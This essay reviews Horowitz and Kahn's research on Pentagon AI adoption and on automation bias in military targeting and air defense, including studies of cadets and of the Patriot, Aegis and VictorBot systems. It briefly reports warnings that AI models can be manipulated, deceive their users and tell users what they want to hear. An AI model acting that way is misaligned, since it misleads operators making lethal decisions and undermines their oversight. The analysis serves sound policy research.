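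The other problem was money. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years and had no separate fund, so the Pentagon had to find the money within its regular budget. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which left spending largely frozen along the previous year's lines. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn argued in *The National Interest* that an outdated budget process keeps the military from adopting and scaling new technology fast enough to deter threats, according to CSET's summary. CERL's *Changing how the Pentagon budgets is a ‘strategic imperative’*, a notice from a University of Pennsylvania law and ethics center, identifies the process as Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, the Pentagon's system for turning plans into spending. In the 2023 study, Kahn had attributed slow adoption mainly to the Pentagon's organization,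 buying and hiring, while the budget argument also involves Congress, which a defense secretary has no power to reorganize.

The Pentagon dropped the Replicator name but kept its approach, moving the program into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225.9 million in the 2026 budget. By May 2026 the sum at stake was far larger, as the title of Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) indicates. Kahn feared in 2023 that one disappointing program would lead the Pentagon to retreat from autonomy, but that has not happened.

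### Adoption before breakthroughs

Kahn and Horowitz have since applied the argument to AI policy as a whole. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they warned Washington against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human thinking, and wanted it to prioritize the rapid use of existing AI instead. They noted that electricity took more than a century to get from the first experiments to household outlets. They recommended training for public employees, better government data and computing, and billions of dollars in purchases, especially for the Pentagon.

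They also described the leading models as shallow reasoners with many of the same weaknesses as in 2022, a description that is now out of date. The case for adoption can still hold without it, since a more capable model is of little use to an organization that cannot get it into service. But better models have also made adoption more valuable, so pursuing frontier models and using existing ones conflict less than the essay implied.

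Some of the essay's evidence weakens the 2023 diagnosis. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of private AI pilot projects never reached production, often because the product did not fit the problem or the existing systems. If most pilot projects fail even at companies with no Pentagon rules, then some of the military's failures have the same ordinary causes. The low share of military projects that become programs is not enough to show that the military is too cautious.

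Their work on drones makes the argument more urgent. In an April 2026 article for *The Conversation*, which LLRX summarizes, they argued that commercial manufacturing, precision guidance and AI have "democratized" accurate strikes. Armed groups can now buy a capability that once belonged to rich states. A US military that is slow to adopt new technology could therefore lose ground to militias as well as to China, and any lead it gains from cheap drones may be brief.

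### Acceleration and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's official position in 2026 is close to what Kahn had asked for, and in places goes beyond it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, which calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components." According to the strategy, the military must reinvent how it operates rather than just add AI to existing routines. Kahn made the same distinction in 2023, when she wrote that AI had not yet produced a military innovation because it had not changed how the armed forces fight.

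In the war with Iran, Maven, now a Palantir product called the Maven Smart System, helped speed up an air campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted by Steckler, said computer vision had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

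This seems to be more than incremental change, but 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, far fewer than Maven could reportedly process. If the figures are comparable, finding targets was no longer what limited the campaign. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not fundamentally change how America fights. He compares them to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

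He groups the remaining barriers into eight kinds, which are technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Several match Kahn's. The manager of an Army AI program said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabeled. The Army also spent 12 years replacing its fitness test. Other barriers get much less attention in *Risky Incrementalism*. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Mass production would require alternatives to Chinese parts, and those alternatives do not yet exist.

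In 2023, Kahn described software as harder for the Pentagon to adopt than hardware, because the Pentagon's buying rules suited hardware. That order has since reversed. Steckler finds software-only AI easier to build and spread, while autonomous drones remain among the hardest cases. An organization with a working data platform, as Maven's users had, can add a new model to it, whereas every drone needs a factory, a battery and a trained unit. Even in Ukraine, where both sides make millions of uncrewed systems a year, nearly all of the small attack drones depend on a human pilot.

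It is harder to judge whether the United States is keeping pace with China. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, told Semafor in March 2026, "We're not keeping up." Hegseth maintained that the key changes had already been made. Kahn's study does not settle the question, because it mostly compares the Pentagon with its own plans and with American industry, and contains little evidence of how much AI Chinese units use.

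### The case against hurrying

Critics of rapid adoption can point to that gap. If knowledge of AI spreads quickly and no country can lock the others out, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, then a country should lose little by being second. A cautious military could wait for others to find the failures, then copy what works. Haste also has visible drawbacks. Replicator included systems that were not ready. CNAS (2026) warns that general-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have been shown to deceive their own users. Steckler adds that carelessly delegating lethal decisions could make wars easier to start.

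The counterargument is that a military can copy a product much faster than it can copy the organization around it. Using autonomous drones well requires new doctrine, training, supply lines and factories, and Steckler doubts there would be time to build these once a major war had begun. Maven, the system that sped up strikes in 2026, had been in development since 2017, which supports this point. This is a good argument for early experiments, training and investment in production, but a weaker one for fielding any particular system before it is ready.

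In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn supported Hegseth's plan to overhaul military buying and gave the Trump administration credit for it. They called falling behind a far greater risk than overspending or moving too quickly, and agreed with Hegseth that an 85 percent solution now is better than an unachievable perfect one. But they warned that cuts to testing could mean "going too far," because equipment that arrives quickly is no use if it doesn't work. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to keep testing and oversight, but to modernize them.

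An 85 percent solution makes most sense for cheap drones, because their flaws mainly mean losing more machines. A targeting system that processes 5,000 targets a day with a 1 percent error rate would make 50 mistakes daily, and those mistakes could harm civilians. The 2022 article's advice to slow down at implementation applies most strongly to targeting software, but the Pentagon has moved fastest there.

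## Whether people trust military AI too much or too little

The people who review a targeting system's output partly determine whether its mistakes do harm, and they can err in two opposite ways. They may accept bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice in favor of their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Commanders have reason to fear both too much trust in AI and too little. A crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft because it believes a false identification, or an airliner because it ignores a correct one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can also make operators miss a threat because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that researchers worry more about automation bias than about aversion to AI, although aversion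 can do as much harm.

### From opinions to behavior

In an early study of opinions about AI, *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) used an October 2020 survey of a representative sample of 690 American local officials. The survey covered nine possible uses of AI. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 38 percentage points for monitoring military targets, but opponents outnumbered supporters by 12 points for the use of military force. Officials who already used AI were more likely to support the monitoring, but there was no clear link for the use of force.

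People's opinions about a machine are a poor guide to what they will do when they have to use it. In the same survey, 39 percent of the officials supported the development of self-driving cars more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, while only 10 percent were more willing to ride in one than to support their development. Horowitz, Kahn, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied attitudes again in *Adopting AI: how familiarity breeds both trust and contempt* (2023). Kahn later cited the paper to support the point that people bring their own experiences and biases to AI systems.

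In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied behavior through a 2022 experiment with about 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The countries were the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Sweden, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training"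 or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short AI course could make soldiers too trusting before further training makes them careful. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

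There are other reasons to read the curve cautiously too. It shows how much people relied on advice rather than automation bias, because in many rounds the advice was right and people were correct to switch. The drop at the high end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Finally, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five two-choice practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

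Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else at this task. That is doubtful, because soldiers practice such tasks, work in crews, follow orders and know that people may die. A survey of the public can show which cues make people more or less willing to take a machine's advice, but not how often a trained crew would take bad advice.

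### Testing cadets

In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues tested the assumption on people in military training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task, and their results were compared with those of the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all trials, against 9 percent for the public. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

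So future officers differed from the public in a reassuring way. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training may be the reason, but they say they cannot prove it. The study compares cadets at one American academy with people in nine countries who took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this difference in skill, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of nationality, survey date or the kind of person who gets into West Point.

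The finding on aversion is less certain. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that aversion was the more common error and that the cadets' training had not reduced it. But the cadet figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number one would expect if it counted every easier round with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds had an AI adviser. If the count includes every such round, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who had already given the right answer and sensibly kept it. The automation bias result is less affected by this problem, because a person can only switch to a wrong answer after first giving the right one.

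Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label didn't indicate whether the advice was accurate. If officers trust whatever has passed its tests, their safety depends on how good those tests are, which is another reason for Kahn's warning that the Pentagon should not cut testing too far.

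### Drivers and pilots

Experiments like these isolate one person and one piece of advice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the November 2024 CSET report, Kahn and colleagues argued that over-trust also comes from the machine's design and the rules of the organization that uses it. They studied accidents at each of these levels.

Tesla's driver-assistance software is their example of how users contribute to the problem. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Federal regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings. The update required no training, and drivers could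 ignore the written summary. Four months later the regulators opened a new investigation into whether the update worked.

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, so their accidents are better evidence about design. Airbus builds hard limits into its flight controls, which stop a pilot from making maneuvers that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing's soft limits warn the pilot, who can override them. Both companies have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues do not rank the two approaches. They argue that problems arise when a company departs from its own approach or fails to explain a change.

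Their Boeing case is the 737 Max, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software to prevent stalls and had not explained it well to pilots. The crashes are better evidence of bad design than of automation bias, since pilots can hardly over-trust software they know little about. Air France Flight 447 is a better example of automation bias. In 2009 ice disrupted the Airbus's speed readings and the autopilot shut off. With many alarms sounding, the crew stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic. Automation had made stalls so rare that pilots had little practice in handling them.

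### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis make the most useful comparison because the two air defense systems offer nearly the same levels of automation. At the manual setting, a person identifies each radar contact from its position, speed, electronic emissions and whether it answers a coded signal as friendly aircraft do. At a middle setting, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. At the most automatic setting, the system fires on anything that meets preset criteria unless someone stops it.

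The Army favored automation. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not on its automatic setting, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Those incidents are the report's best evidence for its central claim, because the human in the loop had the power to refuse.

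After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the operator's difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic," according to Breaking Defense. Monitoring a machine that is nearly always right does little to prepare operators to respond when it makes a mistake.

The Navy tended to rely on people more than on automation. Several sailors help identify a contact on Aegis, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

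Kahn has described this error in two ways. In the 2024 report, she and her co-authors wrote that the crew did not seem to recognize the information, while the 2026 paper on cadets says the crew "rejected" it. Only rejection is algorithm aversion, and a crew that distrusts its system needs experience of when the system is right. If the crew instead misread the display under stress, it needs a better display.

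The contrast between the services is also not clear-cut. One of the main documents the report uses to show the Navy's distrust of automation is a 1991 training manual that warns of faulty identification equipment. The manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so some of the Navy's caution may have been a result of the accident. The Army also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which gave it a practical reason to prefer automatic firing. Two disasters 15 years apart cannot show which approach is safer, and Kahn and colleagues do not say that they do. The cases do show that people can fail under either set of rules, even with similar machines.

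Their recommendations follow the three levels. Organizations should set standards for what users must understand before they operate a system, and retest users after major changes. Designers should keep to a consistent approach and explain any departure from it to existing users. Armed forces should review their rules regularly so that they still fit what the technology can do. This advice is sensible but general, and the report gives no measure of how much any of these steps reduces errors.

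### Is a human in the loop enough?

In her 2025 essay, Kahn wrote that relying on a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security." Human intervention can even add risk. When a Navy F/A-18 is catapulted off a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely.

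The example shows that human control is not always safer, but it has little bearing on targeting. A catapult launch is the same physical task every time, engineers can test it repeatedly, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is in it and who is nearby, and the evidence is often incomplete.

Military leaders still offer human control as their main reassurance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." In the same post he said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His promise that humans will decide doesn't specify how much time they will have, what they can check or whether they can refuse without holding up the operation.

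A better case for human control than Cooper's is that a person can doubt a machine for reasons nobody programmed, as Petrov did in 1983, and can answer for the decision afterward. Kahn accepts the second point, and expects militaries to hold commanders and operators responsible for autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground. But this is only fair if the operator had a real chance to catch the mistake, because otherwise the human in the loop is there mainly to take the blame.

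The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) shares Kahn's doubts but draws a different conclusion. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), its paper on the subject, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service, and it calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Kahn sees the main danger in how people use the systems, which armies can change later through training and doctrine. The cadet study gives her view some support, while the 737 Max supports ARI's. Certification would also help with the problem Kahn describes, because users cannot match their trust to a system's reliability if nobody has measured it.

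The two sides also disagree about what American policy covers. Kahn writes that the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers all military AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, which contains the standard, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. If they are right, the standard does not formally apply to the systems where automation bias matters most.

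Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Human review may therefore get weaker as models improve. The cadet paper also cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt users to verify a recommendation independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

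### Chatbots and allies

In the experiments, the advice only identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, whereas a language model can also argue for its answer. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warned in 2025 that such models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations.

The Army is building its own system, Victor, which combines a discussion forum for soldiers with a chatbot, VictorBot, that reads the posts and writes an answer. According to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which draws on an April 2026 article in *WIRED*, the system uses more than 500 collections of data, including material from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Kahn told *WIRED* that the project showed how AI could free people from back-office work. She also thought the big AI companies would have "a comparative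 advantage," so the Army might eventually bring one in.

Back-office work is a good place to start, since a clerk usually has time to notice and correct a mistake. But the Army has larger plans for Victor, which it demonstrated by asking how to set up electronic warfare equipment for a mission. When the Army released the app to a first group of testers in August 2026, its announcement, *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), referred to leaders who make "split-second, critical decisions under extreme pressure." The Army planned a wider launch that fall.

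VictorBot cites the posts it used, so a soldier can check the answer. The research supports this kind of checking, but it only helps someone who has time to read the posts. It also does little to reveal a relevant warning that the program left out, and the experiments did not test errors of that kind. Another danger, Scharre told *WIRED*, is that chatbots tend to say what users want to hear, which would be especially worrying in intelligence analysis. An operator who already suspects an attack could then get a well-written argument for that suspicion, and automation bias would add to the operator's own error rather than override good judgment.

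Kahn's most recent work extends the subject to allies. In CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Kahn looked at four uses of decision-support software, with the Maven Smart System as their main example: building a shared picture of the battlefield, supporting joint targeting, deciding which secrets partners may see, and translating. They found advantages in all four and concluded that the main obstacles were political and bureaucratic, including limits on sharing information and allies' worries about depending on American companies. In an August article, described in CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026), the three had already urged Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand to learn from NATO's rapid adoption.

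NATO's version of Maven received its first security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on American networks can take 18 months. Accreditation covers the security of the network, not whether officers rely on the software appropriately. The Army and the Navy developed very different habits with similar air defenses, so the forces of 32 NATO members may well do the same with Maven. Translation is even harder to supervise, because an officer who needs a translation usually cannot tell whether it is right.

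The first recommendation in *Coalition Operations* is to "build and calibrate confidence" in these systems. These two aims can conflict, because commanders who want allies to adopt a common system have a reason to build confidence in it, but calibrating that confidence sometimes means teaching an officer to trust the system less.
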